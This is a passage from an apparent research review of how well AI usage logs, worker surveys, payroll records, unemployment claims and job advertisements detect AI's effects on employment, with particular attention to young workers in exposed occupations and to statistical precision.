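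Yin and Ogut rebuilt Anthropic's combined score for each of three releases, once from consumer conversations alone and once from enterprise conversations alone. Higher scores went with employment that was 0.08 to 0.10 points lower in the consumer version and 0.02 to 0.06 points higher in the enterprise version, although none of the enterprise increases is distinguishable from zero. Because the same software labels both sets of conversations, Yin and Ogut conclude that labelling errors can't explain the reversal and that the difference must lie in who the users are.

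That conclusion calls for caution because both the reversal and the trend over time depend on how the score is calculated. With the channels' conversation shares alone, not combined with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, the enterprise version was also associated with lower employment, by about 0.15 points, a statistically significant result. Between the first and last releases, the estimated fall in employment nearly doubled with the consumer shares alone but shrank from 0.11 to 0.08 points with the combined score.

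Second, the two channels differ in how they are used as well as in their users' occupations. Businesses use the enterprise channel mostly to run tasks automatically. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of its business use followed an automation pattern, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. An insurer that sends Claude ten thousand claims a night may receive the same label as a claims clerk who asks it to explain a clause, even though they use it very differently.

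In a way, this strengthens the basic finding, because any version of an estimate is weak evidence about jobs if its size or direction changes with the product, the release date and the method.

### Correcting for who uses the product

The natural remedy is the one pollsters use for unrepresentative samples. Yin and Ogut first work out how over-represented each occupation $o$ is on platform $p$:

$$\psi_{o,p} = \frac{f_p(o)}{f(o)}$$

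Here $f_p(o)$ is the occupation's share of the platform's conversations and $f(o)$ is its share of employment. They then divide the occupation's score by $\psi_{o,p}$. They do this for detailed occupations, but broad groups illustrate the arithmetic. Computing has 32.3% of consumer conversations and 3.4% of jobs, so $\psi$ is 9.5 and its score shrinks to about a tenth of its original value. Food preparation has 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of jobs, so $\psi$ is 0.08 and its score grows nearly thirteenfold.

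The correction shrinks the estimated fall in employment by 93% with Anthropic's combined score, from 0.14 points to 0.01, which is no longer distinguishable from zero. With Microsoft's score, the estimate shrinks by 42%, from 0.19 to 0.11, and remains statistically significant. Yin and Ogut expected a smaller change with Microsoft's score because Copilot users' mix of occupations is closer to the workforce's. They treat the uncorrected and corrected figures as the ends of a range that contains the true effect.

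The correction also changes which occupations rank highest, from statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. Customer service representatives rise by 145 places.

That sounds more plausible as a picture of who is at risk, but the correction has serious limits. It adjusts only for which occupations appear in the logs, not for which members of an occupation use Claude or which of their tasks they bring to it. The claim that the truth lies between the two estimates assumes that this selection within occupations pushes results in the same direction as selection between them, and nobody has data to check that. When Yin and Ogut applied the correction to each of Anthropic's five releases, it removed about half of the variation between releases in the employment estimates, but only about a third for wages and 15% for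 labour force participation.

The correction also assumes that the labels match users' jobs. $f_p(o)$ is the share of conversations that the software assigned to an occupation's tasks, which isn't the same as the share that people in that occupation had. If a third of the "computing" conversations came from people in other jobs, the correction would shrink the programmers' score too much.

Finally, the corrected version of Anthropic's score grows with the size of the occupation, because it replaces a share of conversations with a share of employment. Cashiers rise partly because there are so many of them. Weighting by size is reasonable for a government deciding where to send retraining money, but a higher score doesn't mean that AI affects the average cashier more than the average programmer. Some of the 93% drop could also come from replacing a measure of AI use with something closer to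 a measure of occupation size, rather than from removing a bias. If researchers apply the same correction to a score that consists only of conversation shares, the result is the occupation's share of employment, which contains no information about AI.

Workers' answers avoid these problems but don't settle what AI does to jobs. Yin and Ogut also compared the scores with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of each occupation's growth between 2024 and 2034. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on Anthropic's measure had projected growth 0.7 percentage points lower over the decade, or 0.4 points lower after the correction. With workers' reports of AI use, projected growth was 1.7 points higher. It was also 1.7 points higher with ChatGPT's logs, which were available only for broad occupational groups, and 1.5 points lower with Copilot's. Managers and software developers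 report a lot of AI use, and the bureau expects many of these occupations to grow. The projections are forecasts, so none of these figures measures AI's effect on employment. But whether more AI use goes with faster or slower projected growth depends on the source of the usage data.

### Helping or taking over

Anthropic sorts conversations by task and by how people work with Claude. It labels a conversation "augmentation" if Claude collaborates with the user, for instance by giving feedback on a draft, and "automation" if Claude does the task directly. Neither label measures task displacement, because Claude may automate a task that nobody did before, or collaborate on one in place of a colleague who used to help.

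Anthropic (2025) compared workers' own accounts of how they use AI with its usage logs. It had Claude interview 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each, and 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentation and 35% as automation. In Anthropic's most recent analysis of Claude conversations at the time, 47% were classified as augmentation and 49% as automation, with the rest unclassified. The professionals described themselves as collaborating with AI considerably more than Claude's users appeared to.

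Anthropic offers five possible explanations. The people it interviewed may differ from Claude's users in general, and they may use other companies' products for other kinds of tasks. Conversations may look more automated than they are because people rework the output after closing the chat. People may also describe their AI use inaccurately, or they may experience an exchange as collaborative even when the text doesn't look that way.

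The samples may well differ. Anthropic recruited the interviewees through websites where people do small paid tasks, although all of them had another main job. In the general sample, 17% worked in education. The interviewees also knew that an AI was interviewing them about AI. Some may have wanted to sound in charge of their work, since 69% of the general sample mentioned the stigma of using AI at work.

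But the two sets of figures also measure different things, which is enough to produce the gap even if both are accurate. The 65% is a share of people, while the 47% is a share of conversations. If 65 people mostly collaborate with AI and have one conversation a day, while 35 mostly hand tasks over and have two, then 65 of the 135 daily conversations, or 48%, would be collaborative. People who hand tasks over may well have more conversations, since each one takes less of their time.

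The size of the gap also depends on the date of the logs. Of the conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 that Handa and colleagues studied, 57% were augmentation, only 8 points below what the interviewees said. By January 2026, according to Anthropic, the share was back to just over half. The same interview answers could therefore look 8 or 18 points too collaborative, depending on the logs used for comparison. To test whether people describe their own use accurately, Anthropic would need to compare each person's answer with their own conversations, ideally with permission.

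Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) mapped 15 million interactions with Google's AI products to more than 800 occupations. The news site Axios (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of the interactions with Gemini, Google's chatbot, seemed aimed at automating non-routine mental work. That is a lower level of automation than Anthropic found, but Google's definition is narrower, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Google also found that the average worker uses AI for only 21% of their tasks, which fits Bick and colleagues' description of AI use as widespread but shallow.

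### What the logs leave out

Usage logs cover only people who use the product, so they can't show why 70% of customer service representatives don't report using generative AI. Researchers can at least ask those workers in a survey.

Usage logs also fail to track people whose jobs end. Suppose a call centre gives its billing calls to a chatbot and dismisses thirty representatives who used Claude to polish their emails. If the chatbot runs on another company's model, Anthropic's logs show only that thirty people stopped asking for help with emails, which would also happen if they had switched to ChatGPT. If the chatbot runs on Claude, the enterprise logs will contain many new conversations about bills, but these look much the same whether the company dismissed thirty people, dismissed nobody or had never offered telephone support.

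Microsoft separately records what the AI does, and this record comes a little closer to measuring displacement. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that a third person might otherwise have done the work the AI does in the conversation. When a customer asks Copilot how to dispute a charge, Copilot does something a customer service representative might have done, and a survey of representatives would miss this. But the customer might never have called, and the logs can't show which company, if any, received one fewer call.

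The messages that Chin and Richmond traced to other occupations' tasks could also reflect either work taken over from others or new work. A salesperson who explores customer data with ChatGPT may be doing what an analyst used to do, which would fit with the one in five workers who told Epoch AI that AI now does work they once gave to others. Or the salesperson may be doing an analysis that nobody would have done before. Chin and Richmond couldn't tell whether users could have done the task without AI, how much time AI saved, whether users used the result or whether a specialist checked it.

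Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) explains that the company lacked information on what happens outside users' sessions, so in April it began surveying users about how AI is changing their work. Linking their answers to their conversations could show whether people who hand over more tasks to Claude also report losing more of their job. The linked data would still leave out anyone who has never used Claude, and probably most people who stopped using it when their job ended.

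## Do self-reports agree with payroll, unemployment and vacancy records?

Self-reports mostly agree with the records on outcomes that both cover. Few laid-off workers blame AI, and records up to mid-2026 show no sign of widespread job loss in the occupations most exposed to it. Many workers say AI saves them time, but very few say it has changed their pay, and their pay records show no change either. The main gap concerns young people. American payroll records show far fewer 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations than one would expect, mostly because firms have hired fewer of them, and workers can't report on jobs they never got.

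### Danish answers and Danish pay records

The most direct test is to link people's survey answers to their own official employment records. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, did this in Denmark, where the national statistics office can send survey invitations to every resident's official digital mailbox. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, they invited 115,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including office clerks, teachers, software developers and customer support specialists. About 25,000 answered each time, and those in the second round came from 7,000 workplaces. They then matched the answers to monthly tax records of pay, hours and occupation.

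Fewer than a quarter of the people the researchers invited took part, so enthusiasts could be overrepresented. The researchers randomly varied the reward for taking part to see whether people who needed more persuading gave different answers, and the findings held up.

Workers reported a lot of change. Where employers did nothing about chatbots, 41% of workers had used one for work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged chatbots, bought a company version and provided training, 93% had used one, 28% used one daily, and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. About 8% of users whose employers did nothing said chatbots had given them entirely new tasks, compared with roughly 17% where employers took an active part. Much of the new work was checking what the AI produced or fitting it into the workplace. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work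 because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it.

None of this was visible in the pay records. Users earned more than non-users on average, but they already did before ChatGPT. With survey data alone, that gap could easily look like a benefit of using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences, comparing how pay and hours changed after November 2022 among users and among similar non-users. The estimates for earnings, hours and hourly wages were all close to zero, and they rule out average effects larger than 2% by December 2024. They also found no clear effect in any of the 11 occupations, or among people who used chatbots daily, reported large time savings or had taken on new tasks.

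Workers' reports about their pay agree with the records. According to RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary of the study, 98% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. This is good evidence that people answer accurately about things they can check on a payslip. If the other 2% had all received a 10% pay rise, average earnings would have increased by only 0.2%, far too little for the study to detect.

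The records are much less useful for checking the time savings. An hour is about 13% of a standard Danish working day of 7.4 hours. If employers had turned even half of that into higher pay or shorter hours, pay or hours would have changed by nearly 7% among people who reported saving an hour a day. The records show no clear effect. Workers may overestimate the time they save, as METR's programmers did. They may also really save it and use it for something else, and 85% of users said they put it into other tasks. Pay and hours would stay the same in either case. Figures on what each firm produced might help separate the two explanations, but the Danish data on firms' revenue ended in 2022.

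Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or clerical work, and this was the only clear difference in the records. The earnings of chatbot users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. The researchers suggest that chatbots may help people enter occupations for which they lack the usual expertise. The job change could also lead to the chatbot use, since someone who moves into IT support may start using a chatbot because their new colleagues do.

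Comparing users with non-users can't detect an effect that is the same for both. If a firm froze pay for its whole marketing department because it expected AI to do more of the work, the two groups would look alike. Differences between workplaces are also harder to detect because so many people use chatbots without encouragement. The records also end in December 2024. AI has become much more capable since then, and most newer evidence comes from records that aren't linked to survey answers.

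### A German survey of workers

Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, also linked a survey to official records. Between July and December 2024, their survey team interviewed about 9,800 German employees, roughly one in ten of those sampled. Of those interviewed, 64% used AI tools at work and 20% used them frequently. The survey defined AI as programs and machines that independently do what normally takes human intelligence, so speech and image recognition tools count as well as chatbots.

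Surveys of firms suggest that between one in ten and one in four German establishments use AI, which is lower than the share of employees who report using it. A share of establishments isn't comparable to a share of employees, but managers may also be unaware of some AI use. Only around a third of the employees who used AI said their employer had introduced their main tool. Workers are therefore probably the better source on adoption here.

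The German study examines how often workers use AI, what training they get, whether AI supervises them and how productive they think it makes them. It doesn't test what they say about pay or job loss. But its sample is linked to official records and comes from people who had jobs in June 2021, well before ChatGPT, so researchers could in principle follow the same people through the records and see who has since lost a job.

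### Young workers on American payrolls

The most detailed recent records come from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at American firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow a fixed set of ADP's client firms, which together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, up to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings and the half-credit version of the Eloundou index.

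Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the group of occupations most exposed to AI. This absence of widespread job loss fits Gallup's finding that few laid-off workers blame AI.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed jobs had kept pace with the rest, there would have been 110 young workers in June 2026 for every 100 in November 2022. Instead there were 89, which is 19% fewer. The widely reported 19% is therefore a shortfall compared with other young workers, not the actual fall in employment. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

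By the simpler measure the researchers now prefer, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The first version of the paper, in August 2025, reported a relative decline of 13%, but it used a statistical model that allowed for changes affecting each firm as a whole. Comparing that figure with the latest one therefore overstates the growth.

This gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and at least as much in the most exposed. The gap in hiring rates opened after 2022.

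### Is AI the reason?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and they test several other explanations. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell behind in the most exposed fifth of occupations compared with the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for various features of each occupation. The estimates come from firms that ADP has covered since 2018, and the 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

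| Feature of the occupation allowed for | Gap in employment growth | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17 points | −25 to −9 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
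| Interest rates, degrees and remote-work advertisements together | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates are an obvious possible cause of the fall in employment because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, points out that job advertisements for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's public release, and fell sharply during the rest of the year (EIG, 2026). On this view, employment fell from November 2022 only because firms had frozen hiring earlier and didn't replace people who left.

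Allowing for interest rates hardly changes the gap in the payroll study, because the occupations that suffer most when rates rise, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. But the measure of sensitivity to rates is based on changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make physical goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected software companies. Dropping computer occupations is a more convincing test, and it leaves the estimate essentially unchanged.

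Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was also diverging from that in the least exposed ones before ChatGPT. It grew much faster during the pandemic, and the gap peaked in mid-2020 at about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level. The gap has since fallen by about 30 points. About 13 of those points reversed the pandemic rise, which was gone by November 2022. The other 17 are harder to explain as a return to normal.

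Education is the bigger problem. Controlling for the share of workers with a degree halves the gap and leaves it with borderline statistical significance. In the sample of firms followed since 2021, the same adjustment cuts the gap from 19 points to 6. Something other than AI, such as disrupted education during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates in particular. The researchers reply that education may be part of how AI has its effect, because chatbots are good at textbook knowledge. They also find that among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the exposed ones still did worse, so graduates' troubles can't fully explain the gap.

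The choice of exposure score matters less here than it did in Yin and Ogut's study. With each of five alternative scores, young workers' employment fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed ones. But this agreement doesn't rule out education as the explanation. Most of the scores rank office jobs above physical ones, and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so a score that only identified graduate jobs might give a similar result.

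Claude's usage logs provide more specific evidence. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, by about 10 points for each standard deviation, but there was no such fall where users mostly work with Claude. Interest rates and pandemic schooling wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

The gap between the most and least exposed young workers may also be smaller nationally than in ADP's data, because the firms in ADP's sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data but only about 2 in the American Community Survey, a large official household survey, and the survey estimate could be due to chance. Part of the difference comes from the Census Bureau's recent changes to the survey's weights, since the gap in the unweighted answers is nearly 5 points.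 The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ most in education, health and public administration.

In *No Widespread Displacement*, their summary of the update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that the estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. Other researchers have found the same broad pattern, though. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, found that employment fell more in the more exposed occupations, but only among younger workers, and that any effect on overall unemployment was slight. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes a Census Bureau study by Tucker that found less early-career hiring in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, although some of the trend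 may have begun earlier.

### Unemployment claims

If AI were causing layoffs, more people from exposed occupations should be claiming unemployment insurance. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) examined claims from January 2019 to May 2026 and found no statewide surge. People from highly exposed occupations filed 30.3% of claims between 2023 and 2025, up from 27.8% between 2017 and 2019, but the increase isn't statistically significant.

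California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) updates the figures every month. In October, workers in occupations highly exposed to AI filed about 49,800 new unemployment claims, measured as a seasonally adjusted three-month average. That was 1.3% fewer than a month earlier, a change well within the usual fluctuations.

Some groups did worse. Among people with a bachelor's degree, claims from highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area rose by more than half. The 2023 peak probably had little to do with AI, since technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The average exposure of Bay Area claimants had also begun to rise several months before ChatGPT's release. Hyman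 and colleagues reasonably think the pandemic explains less of the high claims in 2025 and 2026, but they don't confidently attribute them to AI.

Graduates' unemployment claims rose while ADP data showed young people leaving exposed jobs at a falling rate. These trends can both be true because ADP's figure also includes people who quit. For example, if 20 out of 100 workers used to quit each year and 5 were laid off, and now 12 quit and 8 are laid off, departures have fallen from 25 to 20 even though layoffs have risen by 60%. The two sources also cover different ages, since few young people claim benefits.

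To check whether their method could detect layoffs due to AI, the researchers chose six large employers that had publicly announced such layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. Unemployment claims from these employers had been about 100 a week, but jumped in the week of the layoffs and stayed high for several weeks, especially among people from highly exposed occupations. About 58% of the laid-off workers filed a claim within ten weeks.

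This is good evidence that claims data pick up large layoffs quickly, but much weaker evidence that they pick up AI's role. The graph would have looked the same if the companies had dismissed the same people because sales had collapsed. The test also depends on employers' explanations, and employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's part in a layoff.

Unemployment claims also cover only some of the people who lose work. Fortune reports, citing official figures, that nearly three-quarters of unemployed people didn't apply for benefits in 2022. Claims mostly leave out freelancers, people who quit and people who quickly find another job, and they leave out many young workers who haven't earned enough to qualify. Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise in claims among the young, so their result doesn't contradict the payroll evidence.

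National employment data agree with the statewide claims. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the Budget Lab at Yale found a broadly stable mix of occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the most vulnerable occupations should have shrunk as a share of employment. The Budget Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

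Totals like these could easily hide the fall in young workers' jobs. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. An 11% fall in those jobs therefore removes at most 0.6% of all jobs in the sample.

### Job advertisements

Employers who hire fewer people should also post fewer job advertisements. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by Audoly, Guerin and Topa of the New York Fed, compares advertisements for occupations more and less exposed to AI in every quarter from 2018 to 2025. It uses Lightcast's vacancy database and Anthropic's exposure score, which gives most weight to tasks that people hand over to Claude.

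Job advertisements for exposed occupations fell compared with those for other occupations, but the fall began before 2022 and didn't speed up after ChatGPT's release. The gap stabilised after 2023, whereas one would expect it to keep growing if AI were gradually taking over the work. This casts doubt on the 11% fall in advertisements that Hartley and colleagues found with a similar score and the same vacancy database. In their before-and-after comparison, a decline that started earlier would have looked like an effect of AI.

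The New York Fed economists also compared advertisements for junior and senior roles within exposed occupations and found that they moved roughly in parallel. That seems to conflict with the ADP payroll data, where only young workers fell behind, but ADP records workers' ages, while Lightcast labels an advertisement junior or senior from its text. A firm could keep advertising a "junior analyst" post and give it to an experienced 30-year-old, since many are applying.

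The stable gap in advertisements could be consistent with a growing gap in employment. Suppose exposed occupations hire 250 people aged 22 every year, who all stay until they turn 26, so that they employ 1,000 of these workers at any time. If hiring drops to 200 a year and stays there, they will employ 950 after one year, 900 after two and 800 after four. The shortfall grows for four years although hiring fell only once.

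By this arithmetic, a 15% shortfall in July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, would have grown to about 20% by June 2026 without any further cut in hiring. The actual figure was 19%, so the widening gap doesn't show that AI's effect is getting stronger. It is evidence against a temporary slump, because hiring should have recovered once interest rates came down. But for now, a single lasting drop in hiring that began in 2022 would explain the gap as well as AI does. If the gap is still widening in 2027, that explanation will be much less plausible.

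### Hires that never happen

Suppose a call centre employs 200 customer service representatives and 40 of them leave each year for other jobs. It buys a chatbot and stops replacing them. A year later it has 160 representatives and hasn't dismissed anyone. Surveys of its staff would find no job loss, and the 40 who left generally couldn't claim unemployment benefits because they chose to go. Payroll records would show a 20% fall in headcount, and vacancy records would show that the company had stopped advertising the jobs.

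The 40 people the company would have hired have lost out, but they have no job loss to report. The payroll doesn't identify them either, because it lists only people who were hired.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the most AI-exposed new college graduates. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because some moved into lower-paying sectors. A finance graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed, hasn't lost a job and probably doesn't use AI at work, so most worker survey questions would not detect a problem.

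Slower hiring also hurts existing workers, because they have fewer jobs to move to. Ahn and Carollo found that job-switching has fallen among highly exposed workers, which is consistent with this. They also found that these workers' activities within the same job have changed noticeably more than other workers' have, which fits what workers say about their tasks.

Answers to Epoch AI's question about delegated work could reveal some of the hiring lost to AI. A lawyer who no longer needs trainees could report that AI now does their work, even if the firm never dismissed one. But the lawyer can't say how many trainees the firm would otherwise have hired.

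Employers are better placed than workers to say whether AI has changed hiring. Liberty Street Economics (2026) reports that some firms have reduced hiring because of AI while others have hired people to help them use it, and that retraining existing staff is still the most common response. But a firm that hires less after buying AI may also have fewer customers, and a manager has to guess which mattered more.

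### Records without reasons

Payroll records and benefit claims don't include whether AI played a part, so researchers rely on each occupation's AI exposure score. These scores can help show that something happened to exposed occupations, but not that AI was responsible. The records also contain some self-reports. In California, for example, claimants choose their own occupation from a menu and nobody checks it. If many choose the wrong one, the exposed and less exposed groups will look more alike than they are, which could hide a real effect.

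Linked data help because the survey adds information the records lack, such as whether an employer encouraged chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard found that young people's employment had also declined in exposed occupations in Denmark. The decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, though it should have been if AI were the cause. Those workplaces also showed no difference in total employment, hiring or departures. Because the records include every hire, this comparison would have detected a fall in hiring that no worker could report.

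That is the best evidence so far against AI as the cause, but it isn't conclusive. A firm might stop recruiting juniors because it expects to use AI next year, yet still count as a non-adopter. The US gap has also kept growing since the Danish records ended.

Researchers can't repeat the Danish test with the ADP data because the firms are anonymous, so there is no way to tell which ones use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states instead. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and it fell least in the states that use Claude least. This pattern would be expected if AI were responsible, but the states that use Claude most probably also have large technology industries, which had their own reasons to stop hiring.

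## How quickly, and how small a change, can each source detect?

Unemployment claims would show a wave of layoffs within about a week, the official monthly surveys within three to eight weeks, and surveys that ask workers about AI within one to three months. But any effects of AI on jobs have so far been gradual and concentrated among young workers in some occupations, so a source's sample size often matters more than its speed. Only payroll data currently cover enough people in each occupation to detect such changes.

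### Speed and revisions

| Source | How often | Delay before publication | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official household survey | Monthly | About three weeks after the week it covers | Once a year, for seasonal patterns |
| Official employer survey | Monthly | About three weeks after the pay period it covers | In each of the next two months, then every February |
| Unemployment claims | Weekly | Five days after the week ends | The following week |
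| ADP's private payroll estimate | Weekly | 17 days after the week ends | As more data arrive |
| Job advertisements | Continuously | Days for paying customers, often much longer for research | When the provider changes its methods |
| AI companies' usage logs | Continuously | Up to the company | Rare; companies release new samples instead |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Quarterly | About three months for the May 2026 round | When the researchers change their corrections |
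| Epoch AI's tracker | Monthly since October 2026 | About four weeks | When Epoch AI changes its methods |

The official household survey, the Current Population Survey, generally covers the week that includes the 12th of the month, according to BLS's *CPS Response Rates*. The results come out on the first Friday of the next month. A customer service representative laid off on 15 June would still count as employed in the June figures. The layoff would first show up in the July figures, which come out in early August, more than seven weeks after the layoff. If the representative claimed unemployment benefits at once, the national total of claims would include theirs by 25 June.

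The first official figures can also be wrong. BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026) raised its estimate of the jobs that employers added in September from 29,000 to 60,000. A month later, BLS cut the estimate to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that revisions to the September and October figures removed 78,000 jobs in total.

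These revisions happen because many employers reply late. *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that in 2024 the survey's coverage rose from about 60% at the first release to about 90% at the third. Every February, BLS also checks its estimates against unemployment-insurance records, which cover about 97% of employment. In February 2026, it lowered its count for March 2025 by 0.5%, or roughly 800,000 jobs. Employers attributed about 13,000 announced job cuts a month to AI in 2026, and at that rate the cuts would take about five years to add up to 800,000.

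ADP's weekly estimate has needed smaller corrections, at least recently. On 19 May, ADP (2026) estimated that employers added an average of 42,250 jobs a week over the four weeks to 2 May, and by June ADP (2026) had lowered that to 40,750. The four-week averaging delays the signal, though. If employers went from adding 40,000 jobs a week to cutting 40,000, the first average to include the change would still show a gain of 20,000.

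Research based on advertisements and usage logs often comes out long after the events it covers. The July 2026 paper by Hartley and colleagues used advertisements up to February 2025, and Tomlinson and colleagues published their analysis of Copilot conversations ten months after the last conversation. The companies that hold these data could act on them far sooner.

### The smallest detectable change

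Suppose Epoch AI repeated its July survey, in which 20% of 1,106 workers said AI now does work they or their team used to delegate. The standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{1106}} \approx 1.2 \text{ points}$$

The second survey would have the same error, so the error on the difference between the two would be √2 times as large, or 1.7 points. To be statistically significant by the usual 95% standard, the difference would have to be at least 1.96 times that, or about 3.3 points, so a rise from 20% to 23% could easily be chance. Even if the true share rose by exactly 3.3 points, the surveys would detect the rise only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true rise would have to be about 4.8 points.

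Weighting makes samples less precise, because some people's answers count for more than others'. To allow for this, Epoch AI works out how many equally weighted people would give the same precision:

$$m = \frac{(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n)^2}{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_n^2}$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the weights on the $n$ respondents' answers. If half of 1,000 respondents count double, the sample is as precise as 900 people who all count equally. For the July survey, Ipsos reports a loss of only about 1%, so the threshold stays at roughly 3.3 points. A sample that needed heavier weighting would have a higher threshold.

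With about 1,300 workers in each round, Epoch AI's monthly tracker could detect a month-to-month change of about 3.1 percentage points in an answer given by 20% of workers. Comparing one three-month average with the next would lower that to 1.8 points, but the comparison would take six months.

Detecting changes in something rare takes much bigger samples. In Gallup's survey, 1% of 660 laid-off workers named AI as the main reason. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%, Gallup would need about 2,300 laid-off workers in each survey. Gallup interviewed more than 23,000 people to find those 660, so it would have to interview about 80,000 each time.

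The official surveys are much larger but still miss small changes. The employer survey covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, and BLS treats a monthly change as statistically significant if it exceeds about 122,000 jobs. The household survey covers about 60,000 households, and its threshold is about 650,000 people. Both thresholds use a 90% confidence level, which is easier to meet than the 95% used above. The 13,000 monthly cuts that employers attribute to AI are about a ninth of the employer survey's threshold.

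Falling response rates have made the household survey less precise. GAO reports that 87% of eligible households responded in October 2015 and 69% in September 2025. BLS cancelled the October 2025 survey because of the federal government shutdown (Miller and Pitts 2026, *More than Missing Data*), and the response rate in November was 64% (Brookings, *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?*). For the same number of eligible households, a fall from 87% to 64% makes the standard error about 17% larger.

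In April 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) relaxed its precision requirement for the unemployment rate. The survey now has to detect a monthly change of 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.2. A rise of 0.3 points is about 500,000 more unemployed people. Low response could also bias the results, but BLS says that response rates are a poor guide to the size of that bias. Earlier studies found that nonresponse had little effect on the unemployment rate, though according to GAO they don't cover the years after 2021.

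### Workers in each occupation

National totals can hide a large change in one occupation, so the next table shows how many workers each source would cover per occupation if its workers were spread evenly over about 800 occupations.

| Source | Workers per occupation | Who is missing | Is there a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official household survey | About 50 a month | The third or so of households that don't respond | Whether people lost a job or left it, but not why |
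| Official employer survey | None; it sorts jobs by industry | Most self-employed people, farm workers and private household staff | No |
| Unemployment claims | Everyone who files, where the state asks for an occupation | People who don't qualify or don't apply | Nothing about AI |
| ADP payroll study | About 4,000 to 6,000 | Staff of firms that don't use ADP | No |
| Job advertisements | Counts advertisements, not workers | Jobs that employers fill without advertising | No |
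| Usage logs | Usually unknown | Non-users and users of other products | No |
| Real-Time Population Survey | About 17 over four rounds | People who don't join online panels | Workers' accounts of AI use, by task |
| Epoch AI's tracker | One or two a month | People without jobs, for the work questions | Workers' own accounts |

The Real-Time Population Survey's average of 17 workers per occupation comes from dividing the 13,920 workers Bick and colleagues interviewed over four rounds by 800 occupations. If 40% of 17 people use AI, the margin of error is plus or minus 23 percentage points. Estimates for larger occupations are more precise. With about 200 customer service representatives, researchers could detect a change of about nine points by comparing one year's four rounds with the next year's.

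A larger survey of this kind would be fairly cheap. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025) put the cost at $5.50 per valid response in *Generative AI in the Labor Market*, so surveying 200 workers in each of 800 occupations would cost about $900,000. The harder part would be finding 200 workers in each rare occupation.

The household survey includes about 650 customer service representatives each month if they are as common in the sample as in the workforce. About 1.1% of workers move from a job into unemployment in a normal month, which would be about seven of the 650. That number would have to more than double before researchers could rule out chance using one month's data.

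Only the payroll study has thousands of workers per occupation, but ADP Research notes that the employers in its data are concentrated in manufacturing and the Northeast. More data wouldn't remove all the uncertainty in the study's estimates, because occupations differ in many ways besides exposure to AI.

### Stable and moving bias

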